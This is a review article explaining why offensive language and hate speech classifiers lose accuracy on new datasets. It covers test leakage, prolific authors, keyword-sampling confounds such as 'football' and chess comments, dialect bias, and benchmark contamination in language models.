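# Why offensive language classifiers fail on unseen material: the evidence from cross-dataset and domain-shift studies

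## What offensive language classifiers do and how they are tested

An offensive language classifier, also called a detector, is a program that labels a piece of text, usually a social media post or comment, with a category such as "offensive" or "harmless". Some classifiers return a score instead, which a threshold turns into a label. Platforms use classifiers to remove posts or pass them to human moderators. Social scientists use them to measure how much abuse a community produces. Offensive language includes insults, threats, profanity and hate speech, which attacks people because of a group identity such as race, religion or gender.

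By the late 2010s, the published results looked very good. In *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets*, Badjatiya, Gupta and colleagues (2017) sorted 16,000 tweets into racist, sexist and neither, and reported an F1 of 0.93. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier finds most of the tweets it should and is usually right when it flags one.) In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) rebuilt the system and corrected a fault in the original test, which lowered the F1 to 0.73. They then ran the system on a second collection of tweets, which other researchers had labelled for hate against women and immigrants. Its F1 there was about 0.47, and it caught one hateful tweet in eight.

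*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviewed the dozen or so studies that had by then tested classifiers on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. Nearly all the classifiers did worse, across every type of model. One neural network that had beaten its predecessors on six datasets lost more than 30 points of F1 (a point is a hundredth). BERT, a newer and stronger model, lost anywhere from 2 points, a minor drop, to 30, a severe one. An explanation therefore has to cover both why classifiers get worse on new material and why the size of the drop varies so much.

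### The vocabulary of offence

Researchers use "offensive", "abusive", "toxic" and "hateful" loosely, and the differences matter as soon as anyone compares two datasets.

"Offensive" is usually the broadest term. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (2019), which introduced the widely used OLID dataset of tweets, counts a post as offensive if it contains an insult, a threat or swearing, even if the swearing is not aimed at anyone. For each offensive tweet, OLID's annotators also recorded whether it had a target and, if so, whether the target was an individual, a group, or something else, such as an organisation or an event. *SOLID* (2020), which presents a larger follow-up dataset, describes the group category as hate speech, so in this scheme hate speech is offensive language that targets a group of people with a shared characteristic.

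Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) used three labels in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither. They separated the first two because people also use slurs when quoting rap lyrics, talking among friends or playing video games, and a classifier that treats all of this as hate speech will wrongly flag many people. As a result, "offensive" excludes hate speech in their dataset but includes it in OLID.

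"Abuse" is another umbrella term. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, use it to cover hate speech, harassment, trolling, bullying and profanity. They treat the split between abuse of a person and abuse of a group as the best-established division within it. Yin and Zubiaga add that abuse implies intent, which makes it narrower than offence. "Toxicity" comes mostly from work on comment sections. Jigsaw, the Google unit that made the word popular, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or disrespectful enough that it is likely to make people leave a discussion.

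In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) tested whether ordinary readers can keep these categories apart. They gave crowd workers definitions of five kinds of inappropriate tweet (offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive and cyberbullying) and had ten to twenty workers judge each of 88 tweets that an earlier round had marked as inappropriate. The workers couldn't agree on the kind for most of the tweets. The researchers dropped cyberbullying, partly because bullying is by definition repeated and a single tweet can't show repetition. They merged offensive, abusive and aggressive into one category, and the results were much the same whichever of the three words they used to name it. They kept "hateful" separate, though workers still sometimes confused it with the merged category.

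### Building a classifier

Building a classifier starts with collecting posts, but few posts are offensive. Founta and colleagues estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the label, so a random sample of 10,000 tweets might contain as few as ten examples of some category, which is too few to train a classifier well. Researchers therefore search for offensive posts, usually by keyword.

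Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for a list of terms from Hatebase, a website where internet users record hate speech. They downloaded 85.4 million tweets from the 33,458 users this search found, then drew 25,000 that contained a term on the list. OLID's makers drew half of their tweets with political keywords and half with non-political ones, because political content tends to contain more offensive language, according to *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025). To limit sampling bias, Founta and colleagues drew seven eighths of their 80,000 tweets at random and the rest from tweets with a strongly negative tone and at least one offensive word. When they compared 10,000 tweets of each kind, nearly half of the judgments on the negative tweets were "abusive" or "hateful", compared with about 4% on the random ones.

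Across the 63 public training datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, an average of 36.7% of the content is abusive. They think the share in real traffic is probably below 1%.

Next, people label the posts. Davidson and colleagues paid crowd workers, gave them a definition of hate speech, told them that a word alone doesn't make a tweet hateful, and used the majority label from three or more workers for each tweet. Every tweet contained a term from a list of hate speech, but the workers labelled only 5% as hate speech, 1.3% unanimously, and 76% as offensive. Practice varies a lot across other datasets. In Vidgen and Derczynski's review, experts or trained workers labelled 28 of the datasets and crowd workers labelled 21. The datasets' makers didn't publish their instructions to annotators for 27 datasets, and they suggested for only three that annotators had seen the conversation around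 a post.

Training then adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The three most important kinds of model appeared in this order.

Word-count models are the oldest. Davidson and colleagues counted the single words, word pairs and word triples in each tweet, gave more weight to those that few tweets contain, added some simple measures such as length and sentiment, and fitted a logistic regression. This method learns one weight for each feature, adds up the weights for a given tweet and converts the sum into a probability. Such a model knows nothing about a word it hasn't met in training. (Between these models and the next kind came a few years of neural networks that represent each word as a list of numbers and read a post in sequence. The system with the 0.93 was one of these, with a set of decision trees on top.)

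Fine-tuned encoders became the main approach from about 2019. An encoder such as BERT learns a good deal about English from books and Wikipedia before it is trained on labelled posts. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method. A multilingual version of BERT turns each post into a list of 768 numbers, and a small extra layer turns that list into a probability for each label. Training adjusts both parts together, gives more weight to mistakes on the rarer label, and stops when the score on a set-aside portion of the data no longer improves.

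Prompted large language models need no labelled posts. They classify a post by following a written instruction, which may include a definition and a few examples. Ren and colleagues, writing in July 2026, still preferred encoders. They cite work in which prompting matched fine-tuned models on some hate speech benchmarks, and a comparison across 16 text classification datasets in which fine-tuned models usually won. They also point to the cost of running a large model on every incoming post. The cost argument may well hold, but the comparisons used language models that are now several generations old.

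Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a post counts as offensive. A platform that automatically deletes flagged posts might choose 0.9, while one that only sends them to a moderator might choose 0.4. The threshold affects which mistakes the classifier makes, but not what the model has learned.

### The standard test and its scores

To test a classifier, researchers set aside part of the labelled collection before training, then compare the classifier's output on that part with the human labels. They often repeat this with a different part set aside each time (cross-validation) and average the results. As Yin and Zubiaga point out, this procedure assumes that the training posts, the test posts and all future posts come from the same distribution. The training and test posts usually do, because they were collected with the same keyword search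 and labelled by the same annotators, but future posts may not.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, of which 100 are offensive. The classifier catches 80 of these and also flags 50 harmless posts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are offensive, here 80/130, or 0.62. Recall is the share of offensive posts that the classifier flags, here 80/100, or 0.80. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.70. When precision and recall are far apart, F1 is close to the lower one, so a classifier can't get a good F1 by flagging everything.

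Of the 870 unflagged posts, 850 are harmless (a precision of 0.98), and of the 900 harmless posts, 850 go unflagged (a recall of 0.94), so the F1 for the harmless class is 0.96. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, (0.70 + 0.96)/2, or about 0.83, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. Some papers instead weight each class by its size, which gives 0.93 for the same results. A program that never flags anything would be right on 90% of these posts, but its macro-F1 would be 0.47.

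In older papers, a high overall F1 can hide a much lower score for hate speech. Davidson and colleagues reported an overall F1 of 0.90, but for hate speech alone their precision was 0.44 and their recall 0.61, giving an F1 of about 0.51. The large "offensive" class raised the overall figure. The team trained their final model on all the tweets and tested it on the same tweets, so even these figures may be too high. The mix of posts in a test set also affects the scores. Vidgen and Derczynski point out that if 70% of a test set is hate speech, a program that flags everything has a precision of 0.70 and perfect recall.

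All of these scores depend on the threshold, but average precision does not. It is calculated by ranking the test posts from highest classifier score to lowest, measuring the precision down to each truly offensive post, and averaging those values. If a list of five posts has its two offensive ones in first and third place, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A random ordering gives roughly the share of offensive posts in the test set, which is about 0.10 for the 1,000 posts in the table and 0.50 for a test set that is half offensive. An average precision of 0.50 is therefore much better than random in the first case but no better in the second.

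### Three ways for new material to differ

Domain shift is any difference between the material a classifier was trained on and the material it is later applied to. In the notation used here to separate the kinds of shift, x is a text and y is its correct label. P(x) describes which texts appear and how often, P(y) is how common each label is (for the offensive label, its prevalence), and P(y|x) is how likely a given text is to deserve a given label.

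The distribution of texts, P(x), can change. For example, a football site might buy a classifier trained on tweets about politics. The site's users insult one another with words and references that never appeared in those tweets. People would still agree on which posts are insults, so P(y|x) stays the same.

The prevalence of abuse can change, which is a change in P(y). Under the same site's match reports, one comment in five is abusive in the week of a local derby and one in a hundred over the summer. The abusive comments read the same in both periods.

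The rule that links text to label can also change, which is a change in P(y|x). For example, "That referee is bloody useless" breaks the rules of a school homework forum but is acceptable on a football site, so the same sentence needs a different label on each site.

These kinds of shift are easier to separate in theory than in practice, because a change in how common abuse is can also change P(y|x), the probability of a label given the text. Suppose a phrase is four times as common in abusive comments as in harmless ones. In derby week, 20% of all comments are abusive, which is odds of 1 to 4. The phrase multiplies those odds by four, so half of the comments containing it are abusive. Over the summer, only 1% of all comments are abusive, and the same calculation gives about 4% for comments containing the phrase. P(y|x) has changed greatly for that phrase, although the labelling rule is the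 same. Two datasets should be said to have different labelling rules only if their annotators would give the same post different labels.

### The cross-dataset test

The usual way to look for these problems is to train a classifier on one labelled dataset and test it on another. *xList-Hate* (2026), a recent example, trains on one dataset and tests on the others without further adaptation, treating the task in every dataset as a choice between hate speech and not hate speech.

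That last step is necessary because datasets use different labels, and a prediction of "sexist" can't be scored against test data labelled only "hateful" or "not hateful". So researchers first map both sets of labels onto a common scheme. Sometimes this is easy, as when Arango and colleagues counted both "racist" and "sexist" as "hateful". *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) reduces the labels of sixteen datasets in four languages to "hate" or "neutral". Three of the datasets had separate labels for hateful and merely offensive posts, and the mapping turns both into "hate". The paper describes this as a simplification to keep in mind when comparing datasets.

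Ren and colleagues' study shows how much the mapping of labels between datasets can affect a test. They trained on OLID and tested on MLMA, a hate speech dataset in English, French and Arabic whose annotators could give a post several labels: normal, offensive, abusive, hateful, disrespectful, fearful. They counted a post as "not offensive" if its only label was "normal", and as "offensive" otherwise. Taken literally, this rule makes a post offensive even if its only label was "fearful". They gave up on mapping OLID's question about whether the offence has a target, because MLMA's makers had collected posts by searching for identity terms and so had hardly any untargeted swearing. After the mapping, about 88% of the English test posts counted as offensive, compared with about a third of posts in OLID.

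Ren and colleagues call the drop in performance from OLID to the English part of MLMA the "dataset effect". The name is fair, but it covers three changes at once, namely new texts, a different prevalence of offensive language and a new labelling rule that the researchers partly devised themselves. Almost any cross-dataset score combines these changes, so it measures how much performance fell but doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

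The early studies don't establish why some pairs of training and test datasets work better than others, either. Those in Yin and Zubiaga's review attribute the differences to varying combinations of search terms, topics, label definitions and platforms. Some found that classifiers generalise better from training sets with more abusive posts, but another found that the sets with the fewest gave the best results. Few of the studies used the same datasets and models, so Yin and Zubiaga warn against ranking models by how well they generalise.

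Researchers have proposed several explanations for the drop, and more than one could be true. Some argue that much of the early success came from faulty tests that inflated the scores. Others think classifiers learn the words and topics of their training data instead of learning to recognise offence, which would explain why some have flagged talk about chess as hate. If datasets define offence differently, a classifier can apply one definition correctly and still score badly under another. People may also disagree about what is offensive, which would explain why classifiers contradict one another on the same political comments. The rarity of offensive posts could account for much of the drop by itself, since results on a test set that is one third offensive are a poor guide to performance on traffic where one post in a hundred is. More optimistic researchers reply that the early datasets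 were narrow and the early models small, and that broader data and larger models close the gap.

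## The view that early scores were inflated by faulty testing

On this view, the systems of the late 2010s never worked as well as their papers reported, even on their own datasets, and much of the apparent drop in performance on new material arose because the original scores were too high. The best evidence comes from Arango and colleagues, who set out to reproduce two leading systems and then test them on other tweets. While reading the code, they found a fault in each system.

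Both systems used the same 16,000 tweets, which Waseem and Hovy (2016) introduced in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* The public dataset contains only tweet IDs, so researchers have to download the text from Twitter and can't get tweets that are no longer available. In late 2018 Arango and colleagues recovered 14,949 tweets, about a third of them hateful.

### Test posts in the training data

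The system with the F1 of 0.93, by Badjatiya and colleagues, works in two stages. The first trains a neural network to label tweets and keeps only the list of numbers that the network learned for each word. The second averages these numbers across the words in a tweet and passes the result to a set of decision trees, which predict the label. Badjatiya and colleagues cross-validated the second stage in the normal way, but they had trained the first on the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. If a word appeared mainly in racist tweets, its numbers came to reflect that, even though some of those tweets were in the test portion. The word features given to the trees therefore already carried information about the test labels.

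Arango and colleagues got the 0.73 by retraining both stages on the training portion alone. The F1 for sexist tweets fell from 0.89 to 0.61, while the F1 for "neither", the largest class, fell only from 0.96 to 0.88.

The other system came from Agrawal and Awekar (2018), who reported an F1 of 0.94 in *Deep Learning for Detecting Cyberbullying Across Multiple Social Media Platforms*. Hateful tweets were the minority, so they put each one in the dataset three times. This common way of balancing classes, called oversampling, does no harm if researchers copy only the training posts. Agrawal and Awekar made the copies before splitting the dataset, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets.

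Copying posts before splitting the data into training and test sets can greatly inflate a score. Suppose a dataset has 100 hateful posts and 300 harmless ones. Tripling the hateful posts gives 300 of each, and a random fifth of the total makes a test set of about 60 hateful copies and 60 harmless posts. Each hateful copy in the test set has two duplicates. The chance that both are also in the test set is about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so about 96% of the hateful test copies have a duplicate in the training set. A program that memorises the hateful training posts and flags only exact matches would flag about 58 of the 60 hateful copies and no harmless posts, for a macro-F1 of 0.98. If the data had been split before the copying, the test set would have had about 20 hateful posts and 60 harmless ones, all new to the program. It would have flagged none of them, and its macro-F1 would have been 0.43.

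Arango and colleagues work through a similar case and get an F1 of only 0.66, which understates the problem. They use the probability that an original tweet has copies in both the training and test sets, which is 38% when the test set is 15% of the data. The relevant figure is the probability that a copy in the test set has another copy in the training set, which is about 98%. With the steps in the right order, the real system's macro-F1 was just under 0.80. It lost less than the imaginary program does, presumably because it had learned something about hateful tweets as well as memorising some.

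### Two prolific authors

Even with these faults corrected, the dataset itself had a problem. Two accounts wrote 65% of the hateful tweets that Arango and colleagues recovered. One wrote more than 90% of the racist tweets, and the other wrote at least 40% of the sexist ones. Only eight accounts wrote any racist tweets, and only 1,590 accounts wrote all the recovered tweets, hateful or not.

A random split puts some of each author's tweets in the training set and some in the test set, so a classifier can score well by learning the habits of two authors. Arango and colleagues imagine a program that recognises only these two, labels everything by one racist and everything by the other sexist, and labels all other tweets harmless. They put its macro-F1 at 87%. The shares they report give a figure nearer 84%, which is still higher than the corrected score of either real system.

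They then divided the dataset so that no author's tweets were in both the training and test sets. The macro-F1 of Badjatiya and colleagues' system fell to 0.44, and that of Agrawal and Awekar's system fell to 0.35. The second system caught fewer than one in twenty of the hateful tweets. The table compares these results with the others. HatEval is the collection of tweets about women and immigrants on which both systems did badly. The scores in the top two rows cover three labels and the rest cover two, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

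| Training data | Test data | Badjatiya and colleagues, macro-F1 | Agrawal and Awekar, macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy, faulty procedure | Same dataset | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| Waseem and Hovy, fault corrected | Same dataset | 0.731 | 0.796 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Same dataset, unseen authors | 0.439 | 0.349 |
| Waseem and Hovy | HatEval | 0.475 | 0.472 |
| Capped and mixed dataset | Same dataset, unseen authors | 0.784 | 0.758 |
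| Capped and mixed dataset | HatEval | 0.516 | 0.541 |

The third and fourth rows are the best evidence for the faulty testing view. With unfamiliar authors, the systems did no better on their own dataset than on HatEval. Taken at face value, this means that performance did not really drop between datasets, and that testing on HatEval only revealed that the systems had never learned to recognise hate in general.

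I wouldn't take it quite at face value, though, a careful reader might say, and the details of the split bear that out.

Arango and colleagues tried three divisions of the data into training and test sets and averaged the results. Because so few users wrote hateful tweets, each division had to put all of a very prolific user's tweets in one set. In one division, the user who wrote at least 40% of the sexist tweets was in the test set, so the systems trained without the largest source of sexist examples. Hateful tweets also made up 59% and 66% of the test set in two of the divisions, compared with 27% of the training set. Some of the fall to 0.44 therefore comes from limited training data and test sets with too high a share of hateful tweets.

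The last two rows show results after Arango and colleagues tried to correct the training data. They kept at most 250 tweets per author in each class, which left 5,576 tweets, and then added 1,430 hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset under the same limit. Training on this smaller collection raised the F1 for hateful tweets on HatEval from about 0.21 to 0.53 for one system and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the other.

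That improvement is smaller than it sounds, because 42% of HatEval's tweets are hateful, and a program that flags every tweet gets an F1 of 0.59 for the hateful class. The retrained systems had moved closer to flagging everything, and flagged 58% and 68% of the harmless tweets. Macro-F1, which counts those mistakes too, rose by only 4 and 7 points. The new collection also had a higher share of hateful tweets than the old one, so even this gain may not be due entirely to the limit on authors.

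### Drops that remain after the corrections

Faulty testing does not seem to fully explain the lower scores on other datasets. The systems trained on the capped collection scored 0.78 and 0.76 on unseen authors but still lost 27 and 22 points on HatEval. Their starting scores may be somewhat inflated, because about half of the hateful tweets in the collection came from Davidson and colleagues' dataset and none of the harmless ones did. A classifier could therefore get some of the hateful tweets right by recognising their source.

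Other studies found large drops in systems without these known faults. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) trained several models and applied them across four datasets, three of tweets and one of Wikipedia comments. According to Yin and Zubiaga, two of the neural networks lost more than 30 points of macro-F1 when they moved between the Twitter datasets. Gröndahl and colleagues also failed to reproduce Badjatiya and colleagues' score of 0.93, which fits the faulty testing view. But nobody has traced the other models' losses to the same errors, and Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that the choice of model matters less than the data and the labelling criteria. Swamy and colleagues (2019) used clean splits and still measured losses of up to 30 points for BERT, which also suggests that faulty testing is not the only cause.

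Accidental duplicates mattered much less than the deliberate copies did. Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, searched 20 social media datasets for identical or nearly identical posts. By this measure, about 21% of Waseem and Hovy's tweets and 18% of OLID's were surplus copies. They then trained a BERT-style model on each dataset twice, once as usual and once without any training post that had a near-copy in the test set. On Waseem and Hovy's data, F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.83. It barely changed on three of the other four offensive language datasets and rose by 2 points on the fourth, HatEval. On a small dataset of rumours, by contrast, the same cleaning cut F1 from 0.63 to 0.43.

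Agrawal and Awekar had copied every hateful tweet and no harmless ones, so having a copy marked a tweet as hateful. Ordinary reposts don't reveal the label this way, and a classifier may get many of them right without having seen the other copy in training. However, Mu and colleagues did not separate authors between the training and test sets, so much of the 0.83 score may still be due to the two prolific accounts.

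The author problem persists in a 2026 study of Waseem and Hovy's tweets. Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues, in *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, could recover only 9,523 of the tweets, and ten authors had written 71% of those. The team trained BERT to detect hate in these tweets, then predicted each tweet's author from the model's internal representation of it. The predictions were right 88% of the time, compared with 53% for always naming the most common author. The author also accounted for 61% of the variation in the model's hate scores.

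These figures don't prove that BERT detects hate by recognising authors. The guesses were already right 84% of the time before any training on hate, and when a few people write most of the hateful tweets, even a perfect classifier's scores will vary by author. The false alarms are stronger evidence. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that the model flagged 16% of harmless tweets on average. The rate differed widely between authors, although some of the ten had only a handful of tweets in the test set.

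Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Self-Train, Then Buy*. They trained BERT on one of three datasets (Davidson and colleagues' tweets, HatEval, and HateXplain, a collection from Twitter and Gab) and tested it on another, in all six combinations. BERT's average ROC AUC was 0.67. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful post higher than a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5. When they trained BERT further on posts from the target dataset, using labels from a language model and up to 2,000 from people, the best version for each pair averaged 0.91. The target posts were therefore learnable, and BERT had scored poorly on them because it was trained on a different dataset.

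### Test posts in language models' training data

In the early systems, leakage raised the score on the home dataset and so exaggerated the drop on other datasets. With large language models, leakage can instead hide a drop, because a model may do well on a supposedly new dataset whose posts were in its training data.

How much a model gains from earlier exposure to a dataset depends on whether it saw only the texts or also their labels, a distinction Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) draw in *From Specialization to Generalization*. They think exposure to the texts is very likely for most hate speech datasets, since the posts come from public social media, but exposure to the labels is hard to check. HatEval is a worrying case because the best published score that Edman and colleagues found for its main task, a macro-F1 of 0.71, belongs to Flan-UL2, a language model trained on many labelled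 tasks. GPT-5 mini scored 0.67. *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds. Exploring Model Label Variation* (2023) lists the English part of HatEval among Flan-UL2's training data and treats the model's results on it as contaminated.

When a model's training data is secret, researchers can only test indirectly whether it has seen particular texts. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) used a quiz in which a model must pick out an original post from versions with a few words changed. The estimated contamination was 57–62% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but no more than 17% for three models with public weights. The posts were examples of queer slang, not a hate speech benchmark, and a strong model might sometimes pick the original because it reads more naturally. Still, the result suggests that exposure differs a lot between models, so comparing their scores on old public datasets is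 risky.

Different datasets can also contain the same posts. *HateModerate* (2023), which tests classifiers against content moderation rules, reports that the first round of the DynaHate dataset reuses posts from Waseem and Hovy and from Founta and colleagues. A classifier trained on either and tested on DynaHate would be tested on some of its own training posts, so *HateModerate* leaves the reused posts out. When Edman and colleagues merged 36 datasets, they removed 3.7% of the examples as duplicates. They then trained a language model on the merged collection, and its average score across 17 tasks was 70.3. When they left out the training data of whichever dataset they were testing, the average fell to 56.4. Part of that fall comes from tasks with labels that no other dataset uses, but the score on a yes-or-no task, detecting sexism in one of the datasets, still fell from 83.7 to 76.0.

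## The view that classifiers react to words and topics

On this view, a classifier learns which words and topics went with offence in the collection of posts it was trained on. It can therefore score well on test posts from the same collection, even when the training and test sets share no posts or authors. Where those words and topics don't go with offence in the same way, it flags harmless posts that contain the usual words and misses offensive posts that lack them.

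### Chess comments flagged as hate

In the best-known example, YouTube blocked Agadmator's Chess Channel on 28 June 2020 for "harmful and dangerous" content while its owner, Antonio Radić, was presenting a chess podcast. YouTube restored the channel within 24 hours and never gave a more specific reason. Radić guessed that the phrase "black against white" had caused the block.

Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, tested whether hate speech classifiers make this kind of mistake. They ran two research classifiers on 681,995 comments from 8,818 videos on five chess channels. One was Davidson and colleagues' 2017 classifier, trained on tweets, and the other was a BERT model trained on posts from a white supremacist forum. For each classifier, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh then read 100 of the comments it had flagged. The last two rows of the table are estimates for all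 the flagged comments, based on these samples.

| | Trained on tweets | Trained on forum posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of comments flagged | 1.25% | 0.43% |
| Number flagged | about 8,500 | about 2,900 |
| Harmless, out of 100 flagged | 87 | 82 |
| Hateful, out of 100 flagged | 5 | 15 |
| Unclear, out of 100 flagged | 8 | 3 |
| Harmless comments flagged (estimate) | about 7,400 | about 2,400 |
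| The same as a share of all comments | 1.1% | 0.35% |

They also read 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged, and judged 82.4% of them harmless, 11.9% hateful and 5.7% unclear.

More than 80% of the flagged comments were harmless. The false positive rate, meaning the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, was only about 1.1% for the worse classifier, assuming that nearly all the comments were harmless. Chess fans rarely post hate speech, so even a low error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. *YouTube AI Wrongly Flags Chess Content as Hate Speech, Blocks Popular Channel* (2021), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, confuses these two measures and says that over 80% of chess comments could be misclassified. It also presents Radić's guess about the cause of the block as fact.

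Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh say that words such as "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" possibly triggered the classifiers. The errors do look like reactions to words. One of the flagged comments reads, "White's attack on Black is brutal. White is stomping all over Black's defenses." But the researchers didn't replace the words and score the comments again. They also didn't run the classifiers on comments about another subject, and the tweet-trained one might wrongly flag 1% of those too. They didn't look for hate among the unflagged comments, so the study doesn't measure how much the classifiers missed.

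The comparison between the two classifiers is more informative. Based on the samples of 100, each correctly flagged roughly 430 hateful comments, but the one trained on the forum flagged only a third as many harmless ones. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh suggest that this is because its training data contained hate against Black people in a wider range of contexts. That is plausible, but the classifiers also differed in model type, and five hateful comments in a sample of 100 are too few for a reliable estimate.

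### How keyword searches tie topics to offence

In the most widely used dataset of the late 2010s, the word "football" was associated with hate. A word like "attack" might have that association in any collection of posts, but "football" should not. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, attribute this to how researchers collect posts.

Waseem and Hovy collected their tweets using 17 search terms they expected to turn up abuse. The search returned many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, a good number of them sexist, but few ordinary tweets about football. As a result, "football", "sport", "commentator" and "announcer" occur almost only in the dataset's abusive tweets.

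To find such words, Wiegand and colleagues ranked each dataset's vocabulary by pointwise mutual information, log(P(abusive | word) / P(abusive)), which is high when posts containing the word are abusive much more often than posts in general. In Founta and colleagues' tweets, most of which came from a random sample, the top ten words were all swear words, slurs or insults. In Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer".

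Suppose a simple word-count model is trained on 5,000 abusive tweets, of which 90 contain "football", and 10,000 harmless ones, of which 10 do. The word is 18 times as common in the abusive tweets (1.8% against 0.1%), so the model multiplies the odds of abuse by about 18 when a tweet contains it. If the other words in a new tweet put the chance of abuse at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, adding "football" raises the odds to 18 to 9, a chance of 67%, and the model flags the tweet.

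The real dataset had much the same effect. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on it and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them, though at most 5% were abusive. The false positive rate was therefore about 70%, compared with about 1% in the chess study, so this is much stronger evidence that a topic can mislead a classifier.

They also removed 25 topic words from the dataset, about 0.2% of its vocabulary, then trained and tested again. The F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 0.76. Most of the score remained, but so did many misleading cues, since the 25 words came only from the top 100 in the ranking. The dataset also still contained the tweets of three prolific authors, who had written most of the abusive tweets in Wiegand and colleagues' copy.

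Other datasets had similar links. In a collection by Warner and Hirschberg, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the best predictors of abuse, because antisemitic posts claim that Jews control the media. Nearly 80% of the collection's 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. In a set of Facebook posts that Kumar and colleagues gathered from pages on contentious topics, even common Arabic names were strongly associated with abuse.

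Wiegand and colleagues also argue that collecting posts this way brings in more abuse that is hard to detect. The evidence for this is weaker, because the datasets they compared came from different sites. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, took both kinds of sample from the same source. On Wikipedia comments, the F1 for abuse was 0.66 for random samples and 0.52 for samples chosen with topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". On comments from news sites, it was 0.34 and 0.29 respectively. The topic samples were harder in both cases, but the source of the comments mattered more. These scores don't undermine the football result, because Razo and Kübler always tested their classifiers on posts chosen in the same way as the training posts, and their topic samples included the ordinary, harmless posts on each topic that Waseem and Hovy's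 search had mostly left out.

### Dialect and the names of groups

A keyword list can also link offence to the way a group of people speaks. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a word-count classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They then ran all five classifiers on tweets by two groups of users, which they had identified using a language model built from tweet locations and census data. "Black-aligned" users mostly wrote in language typical of areas with many Black residents, and "white-aligned" users in language typical of areas with many white residents. The table shows how often three of the classifiers gave each label.

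| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson and colleagues (2017) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson and colleagues (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Founta and colleagues | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexist | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Racist | 0.1% | 0.3% |

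The other two datasets produced gaps of about one point, again with more flags on black-aligned tweets.

Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the gaps could partly reflect real differences in how often each group swears. To check this, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained a particular word. One such word was the spelling of the n-word that ends in "-a", which many African Americans use casually. It appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labelled more than 99% of the tweets containing it as hateful or offensive in both groups, and labelled slightly more of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech. It also flagged almost every tweet that contained "bitch".

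So the presence of either word nearly determined the classifier's label. But these two words explain only a small part of the gap. Counting both its labels, this classifier flagged about 22% of black-aligned tweets and 8% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 14 points. Even if it flagged every tweet with either word, the two words would account for only about 3 of those points. The rest must come from other words, and the researchers didn't examine which. They suspect that harmless features of African American English play a part, but other swear words could too.

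Names of groups cause similar problems. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) describes a test of hate speech detectors on texts written by language models. Among the texts about gay people, Jigsaw's Perspective classifier correctly flagged 87 and wrongly flagged 508, including one that begins "Gay people are awesome". Most of the wrongly flagged texts contain the word "gay", but this is weak evidence that the word caused the errors, since most texts about gay people probably contain it. Stronger evidence is that all but one of the detectors did badly on this group, while results for the other groups were similar to those in earlier work.

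Large language models used as classifiers also make errors of this kind, but the cause can be harder to identify. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 errors involved slurs that the group has reclaimed, which the test included for only some groups. When the researchers compared sentences identical except for the group, the gaps in false positives shrank towards zero, while the gaps in missed hate remained. GLM seems to have reacted to the slurs rather than to the mention of Black people. Another model, MiniMax, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 posts that quote hate speech in order to challenge it. Its written explanations describe the words as quoted but still treat them as objectionable, so the errors seem to reflect a different standard for what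 people may quote more than a failure to understand the posts.

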